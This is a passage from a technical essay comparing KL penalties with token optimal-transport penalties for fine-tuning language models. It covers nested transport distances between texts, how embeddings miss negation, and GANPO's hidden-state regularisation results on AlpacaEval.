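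With the entropy term, the base probability of each token j spreads over all tokens i in proportion to exp((r(i)/λ − c(i, j))/ε). The optimum is a mixture of these distributions, one for each base token. At ε = 1, the example gives 21, 66 and 13 per cent. The entropy term also moves the penalty's minimum away from the base model. If all rewards are zero, the optimum at ε = 1 is 61, 29 and 11 per cent instead of 80, 10 and 10. At ε = 0.01, this shift is negligible for tokens one or more units apart.

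Whole texts are harder because the reward usually comes only at the end. Let V(h) be the best expected reward minus remaining penalty from prefix h. Without the entropy term,

V(h) = sum over j of p(j|h) × max over i of { V(h followed by i) − λc(i, j) }

Under KL, the corresponding equation is V(h) = λ log Σⱼ p(j|h) exp(V(hj)/λ), where hj is h followed by j. Its normalising factors cancel from one position to the next, leaving the tilted distribution. The maximum in the transport equation prevents this cancellation, so the probability of a text depends on the value of the alternatives at every position, and there is no tilted distribution for whole texts. Many different rewards also lead to the same optimum under the transport penalty, so one can't recover the reward from a pair of models as DPO does.

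### From token costs to text distances

Unlike next-token KLs, token transport costs don't add up to a distance between whole texts. Suppose the base model almost always writes "cat purrs" but would continue "dog" with "barks". Let "cat" and "dog" be 1 unit apart and "purrs" and "barks" 3 units apart.

A fine-tuned model that always writes "dog barks" has a total token cost of about 1. It differs from the base model only in the first token, since both models continue "dog" with "barks". But its text is 1 + 3 = 4 units from "cat purrs". A model that always writes "dog purrs" has a total token cost of about 4, although its text is only 1 unit from "cat purrs".

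The token sum always compares the two models after the same prefix. A proper distance also has to compare what the base model writes after "cat" with what the fine-tuned model writes after "dog". Bontorno and Hou (2025) compute such a distance for financial time series in *Nested Optimal Transport Distances*. For every pair of prefixes, they find the coupling that minimizes the average of the next step's cost plus the cost from the resulting pair of longer prefixes. This nested distance also reflects when information becomes available. *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (2020) shows that two processes can be close in ordinary Wasserstein distance even though the first step reveals the whole future of one and nothing about the future of the other.

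The time series in Bontorno and Hou's experiments have three or five steps. Text has far more possibilities at each step. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10¹⁸ pairs of three-word prefixes.

### Embeddings and changes of meaning

Distances between embeddings don't always reflect differences in meaning. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) describes the known problem that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often have similar embeddings, because both words concern temperature. A token transport penalty could therefore be small even when a change reverses the meaning.

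Embeddings of whole sentences have related problems. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual similarity scores mainly reflect topic and neglect negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared small edits that reverse a statement with complete rewrites that keep its meaning. The reversals shared about 72 per cent of their tokens with the original, and the faithful rewrites about 6 per cent. In a small test with eight examples of each kind, embedding similarity ranked every reversal closer to the original than every faithful rewrite.

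KL doesn't measure meaning either, but it does depend on the probability the base model gives each token in context. If the base model gives "not" a probability of 0.001 at some point in a sentence and fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, the KL at that position is 2.8 nats, however close "not" is to the other candidates.

### Anchoring internal representations

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' internal representations instead of their next-token probabilities. Its method, GANPO, runs both models on the same answers from a preference dataset and collects the final-layer hidden states, the vectors from which each model predicts the next token. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two models' hidden states, and the language model is trained to make this harder. The penalty is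 a divergence between distributions of hidden states, not a transport cost.

Adding GANPO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chat answers, from 27.8 to 29.7 per cent for Gemma2-2B and from 32.3 to 33.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B. With Gemma2-2B, a transformer discriminator produced the improvement, but replacing it with a smaller network or a fixed squared-error penalty gave scores slightly below DPO alone.

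GANPO's advantage over DPO grew when the models sampled more randomly. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the penalty preserves structure in the model's representations. They also warn that the trained model may inherit flaws in the base model's representations. They suggest that penalties on hidden states and on tokens may complement each other.

DPO already includes an implicit KL penalty, so those results show the value of a second anchor. Jiang and colleagues also added GANPO to SimPO, a similar method that doesn't use a base model in its objective. This made the hidden-state penalty the only explicit anchor, and the win rate rose from 36.0 to 36.7 per cent for Gemma2-2B and from 48.3 to 50.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B. They did not test SimPO with a KL penalty, so their results don't directly compare the two anchors.
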